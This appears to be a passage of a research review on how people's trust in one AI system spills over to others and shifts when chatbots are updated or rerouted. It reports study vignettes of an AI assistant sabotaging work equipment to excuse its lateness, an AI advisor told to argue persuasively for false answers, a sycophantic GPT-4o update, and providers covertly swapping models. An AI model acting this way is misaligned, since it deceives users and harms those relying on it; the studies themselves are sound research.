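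Most of that difference does not seem to come from spillover. Expected errors accounted for only 0.31 of the 1.04 points, and for about a quarter of the difference in two similar studies of disability benefits and consumer complaints. Participants may have been reluctant to let an algorithm decide their case no matter how accurate they expected it to be. They were also answering about an imaginary situation, and a family that really needs the money may apply anyway.

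Another of the studies is more relevant to rival products. The researchers gave 299 people a story about wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and varied whether an algorithm, a person or a brand was responsible. Participants then rated how much they expected another member of the same category to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. The difference between people and brands was not statistically significant.

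A chatbot is both an AI system and a brand, so the result supports two opposite predictions. A headline about "an AI" that gave dangerous medical advice might make readers doubt every chatbot, while the same story about a named product might mainly damage that product. But participants thought people had made most of the brand's decisions, which would not be true of a chatbot's answers. An experiment that described the same chatbot failure with and without the product's name would help test these predictions.

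### When an AI assistant does something wrong

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) included the comparison that Longoni and colleagues left out by having some participants read about an assistant that did nothing wrong. They studied moral judgement rather than accuracy, and they call the spread of that judgement from one individual to a group "moral spillover".

In the first study, 720 people read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a person for others. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, how likely it was to act morally, and how much moral concern it deserved. They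 also rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general on the same three measures.

Bad behaviour made people think worse of the assistant and its group on these measures. On average, people rated chatbot assistants in general 3.93 out of 7 for immoral action after the sabotage and 2.74 after the ordinary download. They rated human assistants 3.49 and 2.67. The increase was larger for chatbots, but not by a statistically significant amount, so Manoli and colleagues concluded that the spillover was similar.

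The second study gave 684 people the same story about an assistant named Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. This time participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's sabotage still made people think worse of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but had no significant effect on their view of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

The table compares the rise in expected immoral behaviour for the assistant with the rise for its group. The last column divides the group's rise by the assistant's to give a rough measure of how far people generalised.

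| Who misbehaved | Rise for the assistant (points out of 7) | Group that participants rated | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the assistant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot assistant | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Unnamed human assistant | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 | 3% |

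Measured this way, people generalised about twice as much from the chatbot as from the human assistant even in the first study. In the second study, the share fell by roughly the same amount, 24 percentage points for AIs and 28 for humans. Spillover may have vanished for humans mainly because it was smaller to begin with.

The assistant's behaviour also explained much less of the variation in ratings of the group than in ratings of the assistant. In the first study, it explained about 13% of the variation in ratings of the group's immorality, after allowing for whether the group was human or AI. For ratings of the assistant, the paper reports 28%, but its test statistic implies about 46%. In the second study, the figures were 6% for the group and 65% for the assistant. The 6% combines ratings of AIs, which changed, with ratings of humans, which hardly changed.

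The researchers can't tell which change between the studies explains the different results. They gave the assistant a name and replaced a narrow group of assistants with all AIs or all humans. They also had each participant rate both groups, which may have drawn attention to the contrast between them. The name might have reduced spillover by making Ezal seem like an individual, but even an unnamed office assistant may be weak evidence about all humans.

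The story was also unusual, since few people have encountered a chatbot that sabotages computers to excuse its own lateness. Manoli and colleagues excluded 182 of the 866 people recruited for the second study because they did not finish or failed attention or comprehension checks. More people than the researchers expected could not correctly say whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

The double standard may be a reasonable response to knowing much more about people than about AIs. After the harmless version of the story, participants rated humans in general at 4.05 for immoral behaviour and AIs at 2.51. They already knew that some people behave badly, so they learned little from one more example. In partial pooling terms, they were more certain about the average human than about the average AI. Manoli and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and also that AIs seem more alike because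 people see them as an out-group.

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, set out to study whether watching one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. They proposed that people might lose confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, and that people who think more flexibly might be less affected. The abstract of this short paper describes a survey experiment with several tasks but gives no results, so the title is not evidence that one algorithm's failure makes people avoid others.

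### Do people generalise too much?

To show that people lower their expectations of a second system too much after a first one fails, researchers need to know how much the failure should have lowered those expectations. That depends on how similar the two systems are and how much people already know about the second.

The gauge experiments provide the best evidence that people lower their expectations too much, because the perfect aids kept giving correct readings while people used them. Suppose an operator has the same beliefs about aids as the user in the first partial-pooling example had about chatbots, and has checked 100 readings from each of two aids. The first aid was right every time. If the second was right 70% of the time, her estimate of the first aid's accuracy should be only about 2 percentage points lower than if both had been perfect. If she merged the two records into one,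 her estimate would be 15 points lower.

Geels and colleagues found that people still followed a largely system-wide strategy after receiving information and feedback. These people were therefore probably generalising too much, but this is evidence of what they did, not what they believed. An operator who double-checks every gauge may know which aid is faulty but find it easier to follow one rule, like Norman's calculator users who pressed CLEAR on every machine.

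People in the airline studies may also have lowered their trust too much, since they lost almost as much trust in the landing gear as in the masks. But they knew nothing about the landing gear's record and had some reason to suspect the airline. We can't tell how far their trust should have fallen without knowing what they believed about the airline's maintenance.

Neither paper on AI as a category shows that people generalised more than they should have. Longoni and colleagues suggest that it may be unwarranted to judge one agency's algorithm by another's, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different firms. Their participants did not know this unless the researchers told them, and those who learned it adjusted their expectations. Manoli and colleagues found that a group's rating moved 39% or 63% as far as the individual's, which is reasonable for someone unsure what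 AIs are generally like.

All these experiments on several systems concern failures, though one system's good record should also raise expectations of others. Soh and colleagues' participants did transfer trust after successes, but only between the tasks of a single machine. If successes affect expectations of other AI systems less than failures do, people who try many systems will come to expect too little of all of them, even if each reaction is small.

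None of the experiments followed people who used two rival chatbots and saw one of them fail. Spillover could be weaker between chatbots, because products with different names are probably harder to confuse than aids on the same panel. But a person may have watched a gauge aid make dozens of decisions and asked a new chatbot only three questions. More spillover would be reasonable when they have so little experience with the chatbot itself.

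How much a user should lower her expectations of other systems also depends on how the first one failed. AI models make many of the same mistakes, so a user who catches one chatbot giving a wrong answer to a technical question has good reason to check another chatbot's answer to the same question. If the first chatbot declines to answer, she learns much less about the second.

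## Can people learn what is different about each system?

People can learn how reliable an AI system is if they soon find out which of its answers were right. Without that information, they still form different opinions of different systems, but they base them on clues such as a logo or a familiar company name and may be wrong.

### Learning from an advisor's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people adjust to an AI advisor's record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those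 five again. The advisor was usually an AI model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true.

In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

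The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that the student had been very unsure of. In the third experiment, they randomly chose which of the 420 students got feedback. They also made the advisor's job harder by having it argue against an answer that the student had got right. Students' average confidence in these answers was 95%. Some of these students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The fourth experiment gave feedback to all its participants, who were adults from across the United States, and compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. The earlier experiments used GPT-4.5.

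The table shows the percentage of participants who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback? | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI advisor, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI advisor, unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI advisor, confident students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
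| 3: AI advisor, confident students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint, confident students | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint, confident students | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI advisor, confident adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human advisor, confident adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Students who got feedback followed the always-right advisor much more often than the always-wrong one, even when they saw only a hint. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no statistically significant difference to how often students followed it.

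A good record didn't significantly help human advisors either, even with feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to be more consistent than a person. Or the human advisors, who often knew little about the subject, may have explained even the right answers badly.

People also trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for human advisors. Feedback mostly lowered this trust when the advisor was wrong, and raised it only a little when the advisor was right. If people approach every new chatbot this way, they will recognize a bad one only after learning of its mistakes.

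In the first experiment, 61% of students followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. This may have been reasonable, because they had been close to guessing on that question. Suppose a student, like the user in the earlier partial-pooling example, expected 80% accuracy as firmly as if she had already seen 16 answers. Four wrong answers should lower her estimate to 12.8/20, or 64%, which is still better than a guess.

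On the other hand, an advisor that was right 80% of the time would get all four questions wrong only once in 625 tries, so she should also suspect that something odd was going on. If an advisor is always wrong about two-option questions, she can pick the other answer. Students who had met this advisor thought it was about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes or that someone had told it to mislead them.

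### Noticing mistakes without acting on them

Even without feedback, students in the second experiment had some sense of how accurate their advisor was. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things at an average of 3.0 for the always-right advisor and 4.0 for the always-wrong one. Yet they were equally likely to follow either advisor in the last conversation.

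The earlier conversations help explain this. They covered questions on which students felt confident, and there students did resist bad advice. When the advisor disagreed with them, 83% switched to the always-right advisor's answer and 53% to the always-wrong advisor's. A gap appeared in the first conversation, before the advisor had any record, and it did not grow. Students were apparently judging each argument by what they knew about the subject. They knew too little to do that on the last question, and they had not become warier of the advisor itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

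The ratings may also reflect students' own earlier choices. Someone who has just rejected an advisor's answer twice is likely to say that it made mistakes. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it erred did not depend on how often it actually had. The gap between arguments for true and false answers in that experiment also started small and then grew, which is harder to explain by knowledge of the subject alone.

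Even with feedback, people could rate an advisor as unreliable and still follow it. Students in the first experiment gave the always-wrong advisor only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice.

Each participant met only one advisor, for five short conversations, and earned nothing extra for right answers. The advisor also argued for false answers on purpose, which may be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake. Outside an experiment, how soon users find out that an answer was wrong depends on the subject. They can test a spreadsheet formula right away, but bad advice about a pension may take years to show. Users may therefore learn which chatbot is better at formulas long before they learn which one gives better pension advice.

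### Four voices instead of one

In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, a voice assistant immediately told students whether it had set the lights correctly each time they used it. The experiment tested whether humanlike design would lead students to judge each room's automation separately. Half of the 82 students had one assistant for all four rooms. The others had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. After 12 of the 60 rounds, the living-room automation became unreliable, while the automation in the other three rooms kept working perfectly.

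With four voices, students' average trust in the living-room automation fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and their trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. The researchers had hoped for this component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, because students changed their opinion of rooms whose reliability had not changed.

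That interpretation is doubtful. Students who saw the house as one unit should have trusted the good rooms less after the living room failed. But by the end, students with one voice rated the good rooms about 44 points above the living room, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. Their trust in the perfect rooms was also closer to what those rooms deserved. The researchers acknowledge that these students may simply have become better calibrated, but prefer their own explanation.

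The number of voices did not significantly affect how much students used each room's automation. Across the two groups, use went up in the perfect rooms. The rooms already had different names in the app, which may have been enough for students to keep track of them.

People don't always trust systems separately just because the systems look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues with four drones, which either looked alike or differed in colour, size and wing shape. People showed system-wide trust in both cases. Practice may matter more than appearance. Only three of the experiments on machines with several components lasted more than one day, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust, but nobody had tested the effect of practice directly.

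### Two names for one AI model

Outside the laboratory, people do form separate opinions of the chatbots they use. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, 2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that had its own chatbot. The university designed the interface, with its logo and colours, but the chatbot ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as ChatGPT did at the time. Of the 526 participants, 116 used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT at least once a month and answered the same questions about each.

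On five-point scales, these 116 people had fewer privacy concerns about the university's chatbot than about ChatGPT (2.38 versus 3.61) and trusted it more (3.60 versus 3.08). They also reported fewer false or invented statements from the university's chatbot (3.23 versus 3.85). They found the two about equally useful.

They were right that the university's chatbot had stronger privacy safeguards. It processed data within the European Union, and the university's arrangement kept chats from being used to train AI models. But not everyone knew such details. In a five-question quiz about the chatbot, 22% got everything right and 15% got nothing right.

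The belief about false statements has much less support. The researchers gave both chatbots 50 questions that often draw answers based on common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. That gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think the university's chatbot was better. On a separate test with 10,000 examples, the two were almost equally good at recognising false statements (72% and 70%). The university's chatbot also offered other AI models, but people who had never switched from GPT-4o held the same opinions as everyone else.

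Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's logo made people less alert to mistakes. ChatGPT also had a permanent reminder under the text box that it could be wrong, while the university's chatbot had a warning only on its login page. A survey can't show whether the logo or the warnings caused the difference. People also used ChatGPT more often, and for private purposes as well as work, which gave them more chances to notice its mistakes. The researchers asked them to consider only work or study, but people may not remember which mistake happened where.

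These users evidently had a separate mental model of each chatbot. They were right about which one protected privacy better and probably wrong about which one made fewer mistakes. This error may have done little harm, because they said they were about equally cautious with both, although the caution questions did not form a very consistent scale.

### What users notice and what they miss

A familiar logo also affected where people thought a chatbot sent their data. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used chatbots. Each went through the steps of booking a hotel with Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels, and with ChatGPT, which searched through an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information had gone.

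The drawings of Gemini fell into four types. Four people thought Gemini took the lead in the booking, with some help from Google. Another four saw Gemini as an interface for passing their details to Google, which did most of the work. Four more drew Gemini and Google as the same thing. The remaining nine left Google out and drew Gemini sending their details straight to the hotel service. All 21 people drew ChatGPT passing information straight to Expedia and left out its developer, OpenAI.

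All but one of the participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think this was partly because people recognised the Expedia logo in ChatGPT and knew what the company did. Most overlooked the Google Hotels logo in Gemini or took it for part of Google. Unlike Gemini, ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish the booking, and at least one participant noticed this.

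The researchers consider all four types of drawing incomplete or inaccurate. The drawings of ChatGPT were simple and consistent, but they left out OpenAI, which receives whatever users type. People may have felt more comfortable with ChatGPT partly because they had forgotten about the company.

Users can also notice a feature without understanding what it means. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, gave 16 people four versions of a search chatbot, all built on the same GPT-4 model. The first version showed only an answer, the second added a list of sources, the third added the search query that the system had written from the user's question, and the fourth added a statement of whether the answer appeared in the sources.

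People noticed the sources most and often opened the links to check an answer, but most did not realise from them that the system had searched the web. Some had used chatbots that made up links or added sources after writing the answer. Many people also noticed the rewritten query and found it useful for repeating the search in an ordinary search engine. The researchers had meant the query to show that the system was drawing on the earlier conversation, but people did not infer this from it.

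Whether a chatbot searches the web is one of the most useful things to know about it, because web search greatly improved the models' factual accuracy in OpenAI's 2025 tests. Yet few of the experienced users in the study could explain a particular search, though most could describe in general terms how such systems work. All had used ChatGPT, seven had used Gemini and four had used Copilot. One said that a chatbot predicts the next word, then described it as looking up the answer in a database. Another trusted Copilot more than ChatGPT because of the code Copilot had supposedly learned from. That belief was specific to Copilot, but it wasn't based on comparing the two systems' answers.

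The study was small, and the participants came from the researchers' network. Everyone also saw the four versions in the same order, so the effects of the extra information are hard to separate from the effects of practice.

### Several answers side by side

A user with several chatbots can ask them all the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied what happens when people get advice from one, three or five AIs. The 260 participants, who took part in Japanese, each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

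Accuracy was a little higher with three advisors than with one on two tasks. On the income task, the average was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisors made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

People relied heavily on agreement. When all three advisors contradicted their income prediction, people switched to the advisors' answer 84% of the time, compared with 44% when only two did. This was a problem when the advisors were wrong, because people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three disagreed with them, compared with 60% when two did.

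A single dissenting advisor could weaken this effect. On the reoffending and dating tasks, people with five advisors switched about two-thirds of the time when the panel was unanimous and about 40% of the time when one advisor dissented. When the panel split three to two, its advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people often became less confident.

In a second study with 88 new participants, the researchers gave three advisors human faces, names and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the majority.

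The experiment does not show whether people can learn which advisor to rely on, because all the advisors were equally accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba also measured whether participants followed the majority, not which advisors they followed. Participants found out the right answers only in three practice rounds.

In principle, people can learn something about each system by comparing their answers, even without feedback. If two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, but the user can't tell which. A third system can help. Suppose A and B are each right 90% of the time, C is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A and B will agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but C will agree with each of them on only 58% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). A user who kept count and assumed that all three were better than guessing could work out that C was probably the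 weakest.

This method is risky because real AI systems share many of their mistakes, so the one that disagrees with the others may be the best of the three. Looking up the answer when the systems disagree is more useful, because it shows the user which were right and adds to her knowledge of each.

### How much feedback is enough?

Checking a few answers is not enough to compare two systems. Suppose a user checks four answers from a system that is right 90% of the time and four from one that is right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the weaker system has a 27% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. With 16 answers from each, that chance falls to 3%. If the systems are right 90% and 80% of the time, the chance is still 29% after 16 answers each, though confusing two systems this accurate may do no harm.

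Learning what each system gets wrong takes longer, because the user needs enough examples of each kind of question. The player in the assembly-line game needed about 45 rounds to learn one fixed rule about one system. Someone with three chatbots and six kinds of task has 18 combinations to learn about, and may check only a few answers a week.

She also has to know which system each answer came from. A clear name or logo makes that possible, but the campus survey suggests it can also give people opinions of the system that its answers don't support.

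None of these studies tested people in the situation of most chatbot users, who use several real systems with different strengths and only occasionally find out whether an answer was right. An experiment could give people two real chatbots with different strengths for several weeks, reveal the right answers to some questions immediately and others much later, and then ask which chatbot they would use for a new question. Testing people again after a month's break would show whether they remembered which chatbot was which or mixed them up, as Norman's calculator users did.

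## What happens when the system behind a familiar name changes?

A name helps people keep track of a system only while it refers to the same system. Companies regularly replace the AI model in a chatbot while keeping the product's name, logo and text box. A regular user then has a mental model of the old version while using the new one. Some of what she learned still holds, but nothing on the screen shows which parts.

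When the system changes but the name doesn't, the old version's record is evidence about the new one in the same way that one chatbot's record is evidence about another. Suppose a user has checked enough answers to know that the old version was right 80% of the time, and she expects accuracy to vary between versions with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Under partial pooling, her whole record of the old version should count only as much as 0.16/0.005 = 32 checked answers from the new one. But a user who doesn't know about the update has no reason to start a new count.

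### Better on average, wrong in new places

An update can make a system more accurate overall but change which cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know this, she may keep relying on the system for these patients and make wrong decisions about them.

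Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to mental models. An update is compatible with a user's mental model if every correct answer she would have trusted is still correct. A developer with many users can't track what each one believes, so the researchers also define a score that depends only on the two versions:

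compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors.

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a user knows its error boundary well enough to accept its answers on exactly those 80. The new version is right on 90 cases, but on only 72 of those 80, so compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. If the user doesn't change her habits, she goes from accepting no wrong answers to accepting 8. She also keeps ignoring the system on the other 20 cases, although it is now right on 18 of them.

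In the assembly-line game with Marvin, where players earned four cents for accepting a right answer and lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one, this update would cut her earnings from 320 cents to 160. She would earn 200 cents if she ignored what she had learned and accepted all 100 answers, and 360 if she learned the new boundary. Such an update is plausible, because the new version is right on 90% of the cases the old version got right and on 90% of those it got wrong, as expected if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

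Bansal and colleagues tested updates by having paid online workers play 150 rounds of the game. Marvin was right 80% of the time until round 75, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible. If Marvin had been failing on blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others the update was incompatible, meaning it introduced new errors, and for a third group it left the boundary unchanged. Compatible updates raised workers' scores. Workers who got an incompatible update scored lower than they would have with no update, even though their new Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn its boundary again.

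The game rewarded that knowledge heavily. When Marvin was 80% accurate, a player who always knew when it was wrong could average 3.2 cents a round, while one who accepted everything would average nothing. Raising Marvin's accuracy by five percentage points would earn the well-informed player only 0.2 cents more a round. The workers also found out after every round whether they had chosen well, so they could relearn the boundary much faster than most chatbot users.

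Ordinary retraining doesn't seem to produce compatible updates by itself. The researchers trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples of criminal reoffending, hospital deaths or unpaid loans, then trained new versions on 5,000. Every new version was better overall, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers could raise compatibility by penalising new errors during training. This reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but more as they pushed compatibility higher.

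Those programs were much simpler than chatbots, whose compatibility is also harder to measure. A chatbot that answers independently each time, with a 90% chance of getting each question right, would score only 0.9 when compared with itself.

### Do people notice a bad update?

People may accept a worse version even when they can compare it with the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a game-playing agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then offered an updated version. One group only read a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

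Some participants saw both versions play the board on which they had just made their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, these participants chose the older version only 42.0% of the time. Participants who saw a board on which the two versions' scores differed most chose the older version 72.7% of the time. Yet people rated the board they had made corrections on as more helpful for seeing how those corrections had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55).

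Participants had asked for these changes themselves, so they may have been especially ready to see an improvement. But they also had advantages that chatbot users rarely get, including a direct comparison and the right to refuse the update.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

The best-documented chatbot update began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to the timeline in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The name "GPT-4o" had also covered more than one version of the model. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that flattered users too much.

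In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) studied reactions to AI releases using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums. They had an AI model label posts as positive, neutral or negative, and checked its labels against those of three people on 150 posts. Compared with posts about OpenAI's models before GPT-5's release, posts about GPT-5 afterward were positive less often (by 3.5 percentage points) and negative more often (by 10.3 points). People complained about removed features, forced upgrades and worse performance. Many of these complaints became less common after GPT-5.1's release, but narrower complaints about the product increased.

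Public sentiment about a release is a poor measure of how much the system has changed. The share of negative sentiment fell by 10.5 points when Anthropic released Claude 4, partly because its coding tool, Claude Code, became widely available. Sentiment worsened most after the release of DeepSeek-R1, largely because heavy demand caused errors and downtime.

### Losing a companion and losing a skill

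Protesters described at least two losses. One was GPT-4o as a companion they were attached to. Another was their working knowledge of the model, such as which prompts produced a good first draft and which requests tended to go wrong. Only the second is the loss of an accurate mental model, though the same person can suffer both.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment, and about 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning GPT-4o had become part of the person's work. Each figure includes the 6.3% that expressed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal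 as a huge blow.

Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted them using Wu's categories. It identified 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and labeled each with one or two types of reason. About 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, and 28% said it had no equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a shared history of working together, the category closest to working knowledge, and most of those also mentioned trust or the relationship.

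Wu's checks on the coding are unfinished. Across only 200 posts, agreement on the six main reasons between one human coder and the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Users should regain working knowledge with practice, as the workers who relearned Marvin's boundary did, but practice with GPT-5 would not bring back a companion. The campaign was busiest around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, six months after GPT-5 arrived, which suggests that unfamiliarity with GPT-5 was not the main complaint by then. But some campaigners had gone back to GPT-4o in the meantime and may never have used GPT-5 long enough to learn how it behaved.

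GPT-5 may also have been worse at what some people wanted. A novelist who finds it less creative may be using prompts that suited GPT-4o, or may be right about GPT-5. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having both experienced GPT-4o users and newcomers try the two models. If only the experienced users did worse with GPT-5, the likely cause would be that what they had learned about GPT-4o no longer applied. If newcomers did worse too, GPT-5 would probably be worse at those tasks.

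None of these studies shows how ordinary users reacted. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and anyone who liked GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. Campaigners also write to persuade a company, so they may describe their feelings more dramatically. Reddit's AI forums are likely to attract keen early users, and a 10-point rise in negative posts could come partly from people who had never posted before. The posts are good evidence that some people felt both kinds of loss, but they don't show how many did.

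### What had changed?

Many protesters said newer AI models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-message conversations in which a user sought emotional support or companionship. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

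| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models' scores for empathy did not differ significantly, but their scores for recognising a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice did. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68.

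Someone who had learned that GPT-4o usually referred medical questions to a doctor would have to be more careful with GPT-5-mini. The new version fails differently, and a user who noticed only that it felt colder would not know that.

Keeman and Keeman's evidence does not establish their conclusion that users mistook this shift in safety for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini through the API, not the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. The AI judge belongs to the first author's company, and they did not compare its scores with human ratings. A score for recognising and validating feelings could also miss other things people liked, such as playfulness.

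ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, so some users may have correctly noticed a different change. Someone used to flattery could easily find the newer version cold.

### Which AI model is answering?

A chatbot can also switch models without the user knowing. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Wu recounts that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o and began to write about a bereavement could get one reply from GPT-4o and the next from GPT-5.

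Routing questions between AI models doesn't have to spoil a user's mental model. If ChatGPT always treats sensitive subjects differently, she can learn that pattern without knowing which AI model is responsible. Routing becomes a problem when she can't tell what triggers the switch. Suppose the AI model she picked is right 90% of the time, but a randomly chosen fifth of her questions go to another that is right 60% of the time. She will get right answers 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60). That figure is accurate for the mixture but not for either AI model, and it will be wrong as soon as the provider changes the proportions.

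A company that sells access to AI models by name could secretly supply a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the company could save money by using a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. It might also divert requests to another model when demand is high.

Customers would struggle to detect such a change from the text alone. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish the writing of four AI models from that of their quantized copies. The classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers can easily tell different developers' AI models apart. The researchers also tried a statistical comparison of outputs, but it stopped working when only a fifth of the replies came from the substitute.

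A quantized copy keeps most of the original's abilities, so many customers might lose little. A smaller AI model is more likely to fail on questions that the advertised one gets right. Cai and colleagues showed that such substitutions would be hard to detect, but they did not measure how often companies make them.

Users can't be sure which AI model they are using just by asking it. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could usually name their family and developer, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. When instructed that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models no longer reliably named even their family.

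In another test, from 2026, 38 of 102 AI models identified themselves as a different model at least once. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one reply and DeepSeek in another. Each model answered more than 50 times, and one wrong answer was enough to put it among the 38. The test left out the instructions providers can use to tell a model its name, so finished products may make this mistake less often.

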